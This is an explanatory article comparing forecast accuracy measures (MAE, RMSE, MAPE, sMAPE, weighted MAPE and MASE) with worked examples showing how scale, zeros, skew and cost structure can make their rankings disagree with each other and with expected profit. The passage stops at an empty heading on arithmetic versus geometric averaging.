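# Comparing forecasts by accuracy (MAPE, RMSE, MASE) and by expected profit, and why the rankings can disagree

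## How is a forecast scored, and what do RMSE and MAE tell us?

Forecasting methods predict future quantities, such as next month's demand for a product or tomorrow's price of electricity. There are usually several methods to choose from, ranging from rules of thumb to large machine-learning models. People commonly choose by accuracy. They run every method on the same past data, measure how far each forecast was from the actual value, and average the errors into a single number. Root mean squared error (RMSE), mean absolute error (MAE), mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and mean absolute scaled error (MASE) are four such measures. Another way is to calculate the profit a business could expect from acting on each method's forecasts. The two approaches can rank the same methods differently because profit also depends on how the business uses the forecasts.

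### Errors and where they come from

A forecaster first splits a time series, a record of past values in order of time, into two parts. The earlier part is the training data, which the forecaster uses to fit the method by choosing the parameters that best describe the past. The later part is the test data, which plays no role in the fitting. Only misses on the test data count as forecast errors. Misses on the training data are called residuals, and they tend to make a method look better than it is, because a method with enough parameters can match its training data closely and still forecast badly. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore treats residuals as an unreliable guide to the errors on new data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points out that the two parts are not fully separate if an analyst smooths or rescales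 the whole series before splitting it, because information from the test period then leaks into training.

The forecast origin is the time of the last observation the method may use, and the horizon is the time from there to the target. A shop that knows its sales up to December and forecasts March is working at a horizon of three months. Scores at very different horizons are hard to compare, because the next value in a series may depend mostly on the current one, while the value 400 steps out depends mostly on trend and season. Testing a series from a single origin yields only one error per horizon, and that error may reflect the time of year, such as Christmas, more than the method. For series that are not too short, Hewamalage and colleagues usually prefer a rolling origin. The forecaster makes a forecast, moves the origin forward, adds the new data and forecasts again, until there are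 enough errors to average.

The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. If a shop forecasts 100 units and customers ask for 120, the error is +20, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) use this convention in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. The demand-forecasting textbook chapter *Error measures* uses the opposite sign so that an over-forecast is positive. MAE and RMSE are the same under either convention because both discard the sign, but the average of the signed errors, which measures bias, changes sign.

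An error of 20 units is hard to judge without a benchmark. The usual benchmark is the naive forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one observed or, for seasonal data, the last one from the same season. It takes almost no effort to produce, and on some series it is very hard to beat. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step that averages zero, so no method can improve on the naive forecast except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues count stock market data and wind power among the series that come close to this. They also warn that a naive forecast updated daily looks impressive on a chart, because it is the actual curve shifted one day to the right. Viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the forecast error is the vertical gap.

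Most forecasts are point forecasts, which are single numbers. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome. Pohle (2020) calls this the complete picture, but adds that such forecasts are often difficult to obtain. A point forecast can represent different features of the distribution. Suppose a shop's daily demand for a product averages 90 units, stays below 80 on half of all days, and stays below 150 on nine days in ten. The mean is then 90, the median is 80 and the 0.9 quantile is 150. (A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability, so the median is the 0.5 quantile.) The mean is higher than the median because a few very busy days pull it up. All three numbers are reasonable point forecasts. Which one scores best depends on the measure, since RMSE favours the mean and MAE the median, and how many units the shop should stock is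 a separate question.

In weather forecasting, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches what then happened, from its value, which is the economic or other benefit people get by using it in their decisions. RMSE and MAE measure quality, while profit measures value. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives examples of forecasts that have one without much of the other. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, presumably because nobody there was planning for rain. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, but a forecaster may find it very useful when writing the public forecast. According to Murphy, the relation between quality and value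 is nonlinear, and when quality is reduced to a single measure, a better score can even go with less benefit. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, used his distinction and found that RMSE and MAE were only weakly correlated with the revenue of a battery that trades on price forecasts.

### The two formulas

Write $y_t$ for the actual value at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ for the error. With $n$ errors from the test data,

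$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}$$

The MAE is the average of the errors with their signs dropped. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. The root puts the RMSE in the same units as the data and the MAE, such as degrees, dollars or boxes. Without the root, this is the mean squared error (MSE), which ranks methods in the same order as the RMSE but has awkward units such as squared dollars.

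CAWCR's guide contains ten temperature forecasts with errors of −6, −2, 3, −2, −4, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 1 degrees Celsius. The sizes of the errors add up to 28, which gives an MAE of 2.8 degrees. Their squares add up to 100, which gives an MSE of 10 and an RMSE of 3.2 degrees. The signed errors average −0.8, so the forecasts ran slightly too warm. The single 6-degree miss accounts for about a fifth of the sum of the sizes, used in the MAE, but more than a third of the sum of the squares, used in the RMSE.

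RMSE can never be smaller than MAE. *Statistical parameters for assessing environmental model performance related to sample size* (2022) states the full range:

$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n}\,\text{MAE}$$

The two are equal when all the errors have the same size. RMSE reaches its upper limit when one error accounts for the entire total and all the others are zero. What separates them in between is how uneven the errors are, and a little algebra makes this exact:

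$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|e|)$$

where the last term is the variance of the error sizes, their average squared distance from the MAE. For the temperatures, 10 = 7.84 + 2.16. RMSE is thus MAE with a surcharge for unevenness.

If forecast errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE. A much higher ratio points to occasional very large misses. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports two examples from ordinary prediction tasks. On a data set of California house prices, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) had an MAE of 0.331 and an RMSE of 0.509, a ratio of 1.54. On household electricity consumption, the figures were 0.0216 and 0.0401, a ratio of 1.86, because sharp spikes in power use widened the gap between RMSE and MAE.

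### One series, two winners

Because RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does, the two measures can rank two methods differently on a single series. Suppose that over four periods method A has errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8, while method B is off by 3 every time.

| | Errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Method B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

A has the lower MAE and B has the lower RMSE, so the choice between them depends on what errors cost. If every missed unit costs the same, A is cheaper, because its errors total 8 units and B's total 12. If the cost of an error grows with the square of its size, B is cheaper, because its squared errors total 36 and A's total 64.

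Real costs need not follow either pattern. For example, a warehouse with some slack absorbs small errors at no cost and pays only for the units beyond the slack. With a slack of one unit per period, A's errors cost 7 and B's cost 8. With a slack of two units, A's cost 6 and B's cost 4. Which forecast costs less therefore depends on the amount of slack, which neither the MAE nor the RMSE measures.

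A single unusual month can also decide the ranking. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One method forecasts 11 every month and is always off by 1. The other alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 in step with demand and is always off by 0.5, so it has the lower MAE and RMSE. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10 and the forecasts stay the same, the alternating method still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8. But its MSE is now higher, 11.25 against 9, and so is its RMSE. The flat forecast missed the peak by 9 units and the alternating one by 10.5. After squaring, that difference outweighs the nine months in which the alternating forecast was twice as close. The flat forecast's lower RMSE is hard to credit to insight, since it just happened to be the higher of the two forecasts in the month when demand jumped.

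In other cases, users should worry about the large errors. *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (2020) compares two ways of predicting chemical energies, a machine-learning model called SLATM-L2 and a conventional quantum-chemistry calculation called MP2. The machine-learning model has a slightly lower MAE, 1.26 against 1.31 kilocalories per mole, but a far higher RMSE, 2.44 against 1.67. The higher RMSE reflects a real difference in the large errors, since 95 percent of MP2's errors are smaller than 3.34, while the same limit for the machine-learning model is 4.7. A chemist who chose by MAE would have reduced the average error by 0.05 but taken on a much greater risk of a large error. After the outliers were added to its training set, the machine-learning model beat MP2 on every statistic.

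For such cases, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* recommends MAE if extreme errors are rare anomalies that should not dominate the evaluation, and RMSE if they are dangerous failures. This is sensible, but the user must already know what a large error costs. CAWCR's guide notes that RMSE may also encourage conservative forecasts, since a forecaster who stays near the middle of the range avoids the largest misses.

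RMSE and MAE also give the same score to a forecast that is too high and one that is too low by the same amount. For many users, the direction of the error is most of what matters. An airport that fails to foresee fog may be much worse off than one that prepares for fog that never comes, and CAWCR's guide says forecasters may then be right to predict fog too often. Squared-error measures tend to penalize such forecasts heavily.

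### Large products and small ones

MAE and RMSE are scale-dependent, which means they reflect the size of the numbers in the series as well as the skill of the forecast. Using the figures in *Error measures*, an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units and poor for one that sells 30. This is not a problem when comparing methods on one series, because the scale is the same for every method. It is a problem when a retailer averages either measure over many products to find the best method overall, because the products can have different scales.

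Suppose one product sells about 10,000 units a month and another sells about 10. Method X's forecast is off by 500 units for the first product and 1 unit for the second, while method Y's is off by 490 and 8.

| | Error on the large product | Error on the small product | Pooled MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 500 | 1 | 250.5 |
| Method Y | 490 | 8 | 249 |

Y wins, although it misses the small product by 80 percent. Its advantage on the large product is 10 units out of 10,000, which few people would notice, but that is enough to outweigh a nearly useless forecast of the small product. RMSE makes the imbalance worse. Y's squared error is 9,900 lower than X's on the large product and only 63 higher on the small one, so the small product has almost no influence on the result (the pooled RMSE is 353.6 for X and 346.5 for Y).

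Sometimes the user wants this weighting. Suppose the retailer counts both products in the same units, and a unit too many or too few costs the same for either. Y's forecasts are then wrong by 498 units in total and X's by 501, so Y is the better method. The small product has little effect on the average because its errors matter little to the business. The same may be true for an electricity supplier that adds up errors in megawatt-hours over several towns, provided that a megawatt-hour is worth the same in each.

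Y's lead depends on the relative value of the two products, though. Suppose a unit of the small product is worth $w$ times as much as a unit of the large one. X's errors then cost $500 + w$ and Y's cost $490 + 8w$, so X is better when $w$ exceeds 10/7, or about 1.43. If the large product is screws and the small one is electric drills, $w$ may be in the hundreds. *Error measures* mentions an item's cost or margin as possible weights for averaging percentage errors, and the same weights would correct the problem here.

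When the units differ, the pooled figure is meaningless. If the retailer records the large product in cases of 100 instead of single pieces, X's errors become 5 and 1 and Y's become 4.9 and 8. The pooled MAE is then 3 for X and 6.45 for Y, which reverses the ranking even though the forecasts have not changed.

The M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 very different time series. The statistician Arnold Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. According to *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992), Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and showed that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little impact. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) reached the same conclusion about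 mean squared error and attributed it to scale.

Armstrong and Collopy then tested how well such rankings hold up across different sets of series. They drew five subsamples of 18 annual series and five of about 20 quarterly series from the competition, ranked the methods within each, and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.20 for RMSE, 0.50 for MAPE, and 0.70 for a count of how often a method beat the naive forecast. At a horizon of eight quarters, the RMSE rankings agreed slightly less than chance would produce, at −0.13. They estimated that RMSE would need 170 series to give a result as statistically significant as the count gives with 18. This is strong evidence against averaging RMSE over mixed series, because a few large series can dominate the average and a given sample may not include them,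 but it doesn't apply to using RMSE within a single series.

MAPE and MASE remove the units before averaging. MAPE divides each error by the actual value, and MASE divides it by the typical error of the naive forecast. Armstrong and Collopy recommended unit-free measures of this sort for comparing methods across series, but they acknowledged that a manager who holds too much stock or runs out loses dollars, which a percentage doesn't show. For that reason they judged that RMSE describes the size of an error in terms more useful for decisions than the other measures do, although it was the least reliable measure in their tests.

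## How do percentage errors such as MAPE behave?

MAPE divides each error by the actual value, drops the sign and averages the results as percentages:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

A forecast of 8 for an actual value of 10 is 20 percent off, and so is a forecast of 8,000 for 10,000. For the retailer whose two products sell 10,000 and 10 units a month, Method X's errors of 500 and 1 are 5 and 10 percent of sales, for a MAPE of 7.5 percent. Method Y's errors of 490 and 8 are 4.9 and 80 percent, for a MAPE of 42.5 percent. X has a much lower MAPE, even though Y had a slightly lower pooled MAE. Recording the large product in cases of 100 would not change either MAPE, because the units cancel.

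A percentage is also easy to explain. A manager who doesn't know whether 15 units is a large error for a product can still understand "12 percent off on average". *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* (Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios) attributes MAPE's continued position as the most widely used measure of its kind to its simplicity and ease of interpretation. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) collects surveys of the measures businesses use. In Carbone and Armstrong's 1982 survey, 9 percent of respondents used percentage errors and 27 percent used squared errors. In Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 survey, 44 percent used percentage errors and 9 percent used squared errors. The surveys had different respondents, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but percentage errors were well ahead of squared errors in all the later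 ones.

### Zeros, small values and negative numbers

A single actual value of zero makes the MAPE of the whole series undefined. Zeros are common in real data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* gives the examples of monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers and monthly returns on Disney shares.

Some forecasting software reports a MAPE for such series by leaving out the periods with zero demand. The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa warns against this because it ignores what the forecast was in those periods. Suppose a product sells 10 units on one day in five and nothing on the others. A method that forecasts 10 every day then has a MAPE of zero, although its forecast is 10 units too high on four days out of five. In *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* (2023), Kolassa argues that changes in forecasting are making the consequences of MAPE's flaws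 more serious. Presumably one such change is that companies now forecast by store and by day, where zeros are frequent.

Small actual values also inflate the MAPE. In a test on bicycle rentals in Seoul, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* reports a typical error of about 14 bicycles. An error of 14 is 2 percent when people rent 700 bicycles and 200 percent when they rent 7, so one quiet hour can add as much to the MAPE as a hundred busy ones. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, by the software vendor Blue Yonder, gives the example of a grocery shop that forecasts 7.2 apples and sells 9, forecasts 91.8 bottles of water and sells 108, and forecasts 1.9 cans of tuna and sells 1. The errors are 20, 15 and 90 percent. The tuna forecast missed by less than one can, but it accounts for most of the MAPE of 41.7 percent.

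Percentage errors also require a scale on which zero means "none". Zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, so a percentage error in Celsius depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the temperature is 1 degree Celsius on one day and 20 on another. Method P is off by 1 degree on the cold day and by 6 on the warm day, while method Q is off by 2 degrees on both. P has the lower MAPE in Celsius, 65 percent against 105, but Q has the lower MAPE in Fahrenheit, 8.0 percent against 10.6.

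MAPE is hard to interpret when values can be negative, as with profits, share returns and some electricity prices. The formula still gives a result unless the actual value is exactly zero, but a company that expects a profit of 1 million and loses 1 million has the same 200 percent error as one that expects 3 million and makes 1 million. Weisstein, in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, calls the measure problematic for data whose values may differ in sign. Such series also tend to pass close to zero when they change sign, and percentage errors become very large there.

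### Why low forecasts score well

When neither demand nor the forecast can be negative, a forecast can be at most 100 percent too low, which happens when it is zero. There is no limit on how far it can be too high. For example, forecasting 5 when the actual value is 1 gives an error of 400 percent. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that always forecasting zero therefore gives a lower MAPE than any method whose MAPE is above 100 percent.

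Forecasters have argued for decades over whether this makes MAPE asymmetric. In Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, the statistician Rob Hyndman traces the complaint back to Scott Armstrong in 1985. Spyros Makridakis illustrated it in 1993: forecasting 100 when the actual value is 150 gives an error of 33 percent, but forecasting 150 when it is 100 gives 50 percent. Paul Goodwin and Richard Lawton replied in 1999 that for any one actual value MAPE is perfectly symmetric, since forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10 percent off an actual value of 100. Both sides are right. The formula treats the two directions alike once the actual value is known, but the forecaster has to choose before it is known. Forecasts tend to be too high when the actual value turns out low, and those are the errors that MAPE divides by a small number. (Even experts slip here. Hyndman's 2006 paper with Anne Koehler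 put the heavier penalty on positive errors, and the blog post corrects this to negative ones.)

Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, and nobody can predict which.

| Forecast | Error if demand is 50 | Error if demand is 150 | MAPE | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 50 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 200% | 0% | 100% | 50 | 70.7 |

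The three forecasts are based on the same information and have equal MAEs. RMSE is lowest for 100, the mean, yet lowering the forecast from 100 to 50 halves the MAPE. A shop that stocked 50 units because of that score would be 100 units short on half of its days.

Suppose daily demand is either 50 or 150 units. Raising the forecast by one unit within that range adds 1/50, or 2 percentage points, to the error on low days and subtracts 1/150, or 0.67 points, on high days. A low day thus counts three times as much as a high one, so a higher forecast improves the MAPE only if high demand is more than three times as likely as low demand. If demand is 150 on 70 percent of days and 50 on the rest, a forecast of 50 has a MAPE of 46.7 percent, compared with 60 percent for a forecast of 150, although its MAE is 70 units compared with 30.

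The same thing happens with a fair die, whose rolls average 3.5. *Error measures* calculates an expected MAPE of 71 percent for a forecast of 3.5, 61 percent for 3 and 52 percent for 2. The chapter warns that a forecaster whose boss judges by MAPE may be tempted to cut every forecast the software produces by, say, 10 percent.

Gneiting simulated an asset price that averages about 1 but varies enormously, and compared three forecasters. The first knows exactly how the price is generated and forecasts its true mean each day. The second always forecasts 5, and the third always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the first forecaster had the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the third, but the third's average percentage error was about 18 times smaller than the first's. All three had very large percentage errors because the price sometimes came very close to zero. A constant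 forecast of one ten-billionth would have beaten them all, with an average percentage error of 100 percent. The example is deliberately extreme, and few firms forecast anything so volatile, but it shows that MAPE's bias toward low forecasts can outweigh even exact knowledge of how the price is generated.

Companies mostly use MAPE to choose between methods, and there the bias does its work unseen. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, found that choosing by MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and that few practitioners know this. Tofallis proposed the log accuracy ratio instead, the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value:

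$$\ln\frac{\hat{y}_t}{y_t}$$

The natural log of the ratio of forecast to actual value is −0.69 when the forecast is half the actual value and +0.69 when it is double, so the two errors count equally once the logs are squared and averaged. In the example with demand of 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 scores 0.32 and a forecast of 50 scores 0.60, so 100 ranks as the better forecast, as it does under RMSE but not under MAPE. In simulations where the scatter grew in proportion to the values, Tofallis found this measure far better than MAPE for selecting models.

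The log ratio requires both forecasts and actual values to be strictly positive. Tofallis also proved that a model fitted by least squares on this measure predicts the geometric mean, which for two equally likely values is the square root of their product. Here that is 86.6, while demand averages 100. A company that added up such forecasts to plan its total purchases would buy 13 percent too little, compared with 50 percent too little using forecasts that minimize MAPE.

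### The symmetric MAPE

The best-known repair, the symmetric MAPE, divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{(|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|)/2}$$

This answers Makridakis's complaint. Forecasting 100 for an actual value of 150 and forecasting 150 for an actual value of 100 now both score 40 percent. But unlike MAPE, it gives different scores to equal misses above and below the same actual value. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 66.7 percent and a forecast of 150 scores 40 percent. Goodwin and Lawton made this objection in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999). Hewamalage and colleagues mention fields where underestimates cost more than overestimates, so the heavier penalty on low forecasts may suit some users, but it would match their actual costs only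 by coincidence.

Symmetric MAPE doesn't fix the problem with uncertain demand either. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an expected symmetric MAPE of 50 percent, while a forecast of the mean, 100, has 53.3 percent. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected error by forecasting either of the two outcomes instead of the mean.

Symmetric MAPE can score a positive forecast when the actual value is zero, but the score is always 200 percent, whether the forecast is 1 or 1,000. Suppose a product sells 5 units on two days out of ten and nothing on the others, and that a correct forecast of zero counts as no error. Forecasting zero every day then gives an average error of 40 percent, while forecasting 1 unit, the true average, gives 187 percent. *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (Kolassa, 2026) lists this reward for useless zero forecasts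 among several defects and concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous".

Hyndman found several definitions of symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) in the literature, which agree only when all the data and forecasts are non-negative. Armstrong's original had no absolute values in the denominator, so forecasting −12 for an actual value of 10 scores −2,200 percent, and a terrible forecast lowers the average error. The choice of definition matters in practice because some forecasts in the M3-competition, a successor to the M-competition, were negative. Hyndman reports on his blog, Hyndsight, that none of the definitions reproduces the competition's published results. Anyone comparing a new method with old published scores should therefore recalculate the old scores.

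### Dividing the total error by total demand

The weighted MAPE avoids dividing by individual values. It adds up all the errors without their signs and divides by the sum of the actual values:

$$\text{wMAPE} = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_{t}|e_t|}{\sum_{t}y_t} = 100\cdot\frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{mean demand}}$$

If no actual value is zero, the weighted MAPE equals an average of the percentage errors, weighted by demand. It remains defined unless demand is zero in every period. On a single series, mean demand is the same for every method, so the weighted MAPE ranks methods exactly as MAE does. All three forecasts in the table above score 50 percent, so a low forecast no longer scores better. For one product this is a clear improvement, since the manager gets a percentage and a ranking that makes sense in units.

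When several products are pooled, the large ones dominate the error again. The grocer's three errors total 18.9 items on sales of 118, a weighted MAPE of 16 percent. Water accounts for 86 percent of the total error and tuna for 5 percent. For the retailer with one large and one small product, X has a weighted MAPE of 5.00 percent and Y has 4.98 percent, so Y ranks first again.

The pooled figure also depends on the units used for each product. If the retailer records the large product in cases of 100, X scores 5.5 percent and Y 11.7 percent, and the ranking reverses just as it did for the MAE. The retailer can instead calculate the weighted MAPE separately for each product and then average over products, so that each counts equally. It can also convert everything into money first, so that a product counts according to what it brings in. The choice depends on whether the retailer cares more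 about the range of products or about total sales.

Forecasters have tried several other fixes. Some divide the error by the forecast instead of the actual value, which reverses the bias. With demand of 50 or 150, a forecast of 150 now averages an error of 33.3 percent, and a forecast of 50 averages 100 percent. The Rossmann Store Sales competition used the root of the average squared percentage error, which still favors low forecasts, since the best forecast in the same example is 60. Kim and Kim proposed in 2016 to cap each percentage error by taking its arctangent. But when the actual value is zero, every positive forecast gets the maximum error, much as with the symmetric MAPE.

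Armstrong and Collopy preferred the median of the percentage errors to the mean when choosing among methods with many series available. The median reduces the advantage of low forecasts and ignores a few extremely large values. But it is also insensitive, because changing one of the larger errors usually leaves it unchanged. They were surprised that its rankings also agreed slightly less well across samples than MAPE's, at 0.40 against 0.50.

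### Where MAPE works well

Most of these faults matter little when the data are strictly positive, stay far from zero and vary little compared with their average. If demand is 95 or 105 with equal chance, a forecast of 95 has a MAPE of 4.8 percent and a forecast of 100 has 5.0 percent. The low forecast still has the lower MAPE, but the difference is small, and the forecast is only 5 units below the average demand of 100. Dividing by 95 or by 105 is nearly the same as dividing by a constant, so on such a series MAPE and MAE will usually agree on which of two methods is better.

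MAPE has an advantage over MAE if the cost of an error also depends on its relative size. Suppose a government uses population forecasts to plan school places for many towns, and each place it has to add or close at short notice costs the same. The cost per resident is then proportional to the error divided by the actual population. A 5 percent error costs as much per resident in a town of 20,000 as in a city of 2 million, so a government that wants to treat its towns equally should average the percentage errors. If it wants the lowest total cost instead, it should add up the errors in numbers of people.

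MAPE is the usual measure for population forecasts. Tayman and Swanson (1999), in *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, granted that it has many desirable properties but objected to the widespread practice of relying on it alone. Hyndman advises using plain MAPE where it makes sense and otherwise MASE, which still works when the data contain a zero.

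## Why is MASE used to compare forecasts across different series?

MASE avoids MAPE's problem with zeros by dividing errors by the average size of the naive forecast's errors on the training data. That average is zero only if the series never changes. Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006 in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. They argued that the measures then recommended for comparing methods across many series could all fail on ordinary data.

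### Three series and the trouble with relative errors

Hyndman and Koehler forecast three real series with four simple methods, including the historical average and the naive forecast. Two of the series, Disney returns and lubricant sales, contain zeros, which rule out MAPE. In the third, series N0472 from the M3-competition, some values are the same as the one before, which makes the naive forecast's error zero. Relative errors can't be calculated for those periods because they divide a method's error by the naive forecast's error in the same period.

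Relative errors have an obvious appeal. If a method is off by 3 units in a month when the naive forecast is off by 6, the ratio is 0.5 whatever the units. Armstrong and Collopy had recommended averaging such ratios by their median or their geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers. But when a value repeats, the naive forecast's error is zero and the ratio is infinite, or zero divided by zero if the method was also exactly right. A near-repeat is almost as bad, since a naive error of 0.1 turns a miss of 3 into a ratio of 30. Of the measures that Hyndman and Koehler compared, only MASE gave a usable figure on all three series. (MAE and RMSE exist for any series too, but they keep its units.)

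Even when every ratio is finite, the geometric mean of relative errors can favor a method that most users would reject. Suppose one method has errors of 1 and 16 and another has errors of 5 and 5. The geometric means are 4 and 5, so the first method wins, although its MAE is 8.5 and the second method's is 5. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, simulated two methods with equal RMSE, one with normally distributed errors and one with occasional very large errors. The method with the very large errors scored about 31 percent better on the geometric mean.

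### The calculation

With $T$ observations in the training data,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{|y_2-y_1|+|y_3-y_2|+\dots+|y_T-y_{T-1}|}{T-1}$$

MASE divides the MAE on the test data by $Q$, the average absolute change from one training period to the next, which is also the average absolute error of a one-step-ahead naive forecast over the training data.

Suppose the training data are 10, 12, 11, 15 and 13. The absolute changes are 2, 1, 4 and 2, so the naive MAE is 2.25. A method that misses the next two values by 1 and 2 has an MAE of 1.5 and a MASE of 1.5/2.25, or 0.67. Multiplying all the data and forecasts by 1,000 gives a MASE of 1,500/2,250, which is still 0.67. Adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the MASE either, because the formula uses only differences. MASE therefore works for temperatures in Celsius and for profits that may be negative, where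 MAPE does not.

MASE uses the training data for its denominator because they usually contain many changes to average. With a single forecast origin there is only one error per horizon, and dividing it by the naive forecast's error at that horizon would bring back all the problems of relative errors.

Suppose the naive MAE was 600 units for the retailer's large product and 4 for its small one. Dividing by these values turns Method X's errors of 500 and 1 into 0.83 and 0.25, an average of 0.54. Method Y's errors of 490 and 8 become 0.82 and 2.00, an average of 1.41. X now ranks ahead of Y, as it did on MAPE.

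Seasonal data need a different benchmark, because last month says little about December. If the season is $m$ periods long, the denominator becomes

$$\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|$$

If quarterly sales are 20, 60, 100, 40, 22, 64, 104 and 42, the average absolute change from one quarter to the next is 43.1, but the average absolute change from the same quarter a year earlier is only 3. Dividing a method's MAE of 6 by these averages gives a MASE of 0.14 with the ordinary denominator and 2.0 with the seasonal one. Both values are correct, but a reader who sees only "MASE" can't tell which denominator was used.

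The season length is often a software setting. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, the documentation for a forecasting library, gives a default of 1, which means no season. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses 4 for weekly data, roughly a month, though another analyst might have chosen 52. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn in *fev-bench* that changes in pandas, a widely used data library, can alter the season length that software infers, and therefore the MASE of identical forecasts.

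### What a MASE above 1 means

The denominator of MASE measures the naive forecast's errors on the training data, and in the ordinary version these are one-step-ahead errors. Hyndman and Koehler correctly interpreted a value of 2 in their own results as meaning that the errors were about twice as large as those one-step training errors. It is therefore wrong to read a MASE above 1 as meaning that the model is worse than repeating the last season, though this reading is common and appears in Yohou's documentation.

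Suppose the values after 10, 12, 11, 15 and 13 are 17 and 21. The naive forecast is 13 for both periods, so its errors are 4 and 8 and its MASE is 2.67. A method that forecast 14 and 17 has errors of 3 and 4 and a MASE of 1.56, which is well above 1 but still much better than the naive forecast. The opposite can happen in a calm period. If the values are 13 and 14, the naive forecast has errors of 0 and 1 and a MASE of 0.22. A method with errors of 1 and 2 has a MASE of 0.67 but is less accurate than the naive forecast.

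MASE scores above 1 are normal at long horizons. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the naive forecast is the best possible, but its average error grows with the square root of the horizon. Averaged over the next 12 periods, its expected MASE is about 2.4. *EIDOS* (2026) lists MASE values for five pretrained models on measurements taken every five minutes in a data center. On one dataset, all five score between 1.6 and 1.8 at the short horizon and between 4.3 and 4.6 at the medium one. These scores alone don't show whether any of the models beat the naive forecast.

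The seasonal version partly avoids this. For horizons of up to one season, the seasonal naive forecast uses the value from one season earlier in both the training and test data, so its errors should be of similar size if the series behaves as before. To find out whether a forecast beat the naive one, though, the analyst still has to calculate the naive forecast's MASE on the test data. On a single series, dividing one MASE by the other cancels the training denominator and leaves the ratio of the two test MAEs.

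### Steady products count for more

On a single series, MASE divides every method's MAE by the same number, so it ranks the methods exactly as MAE does. Forecasting the median minimizes both measures in expectation. The scaling matters only when averaging scores across several series.

MASE's fixed divisor gives it a statistical advantage over MAPE. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, points out that scaled errors behave like ordinary absolute errors in the standard test of whether two methods are equally accurate, while percentage and relative errors can be so extreme that the test's assumptions fail. In 10,000 simulated comparisons of two equally good models, the test statistic followed its theoretical distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but was far from it for percentage and relative errors. This is a good reason to prefer MASE to MAPE, but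 not to prefer it to MAE, which has the same advantage.

Dividing each series' errors by its naive MAE gives the series different weights. A one-unit error counts for more on a product with steady sales than on one with erratic sales, even if both errors cost the same. For example, if two products have the same price and margin but naive MAEs of 2 and 20 units, a one-unit error counts ten times as much on the first product as on the second.

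| | Error on the steady product | Error on the erratic product | Average MASE | Total error in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 1 | 20 | 0.75 | 21 |
| Method Y | 3 | 12 | 1.05 | 15 |

X has the lower MASE, but Y is wrong by 6 fewer units and so costs the retailer less. A researcher comparing how well the methods work across a variety of series may still prefer X, since it did well relative to how hard each series was to forecast.

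### Arithmetic or geometric averaging

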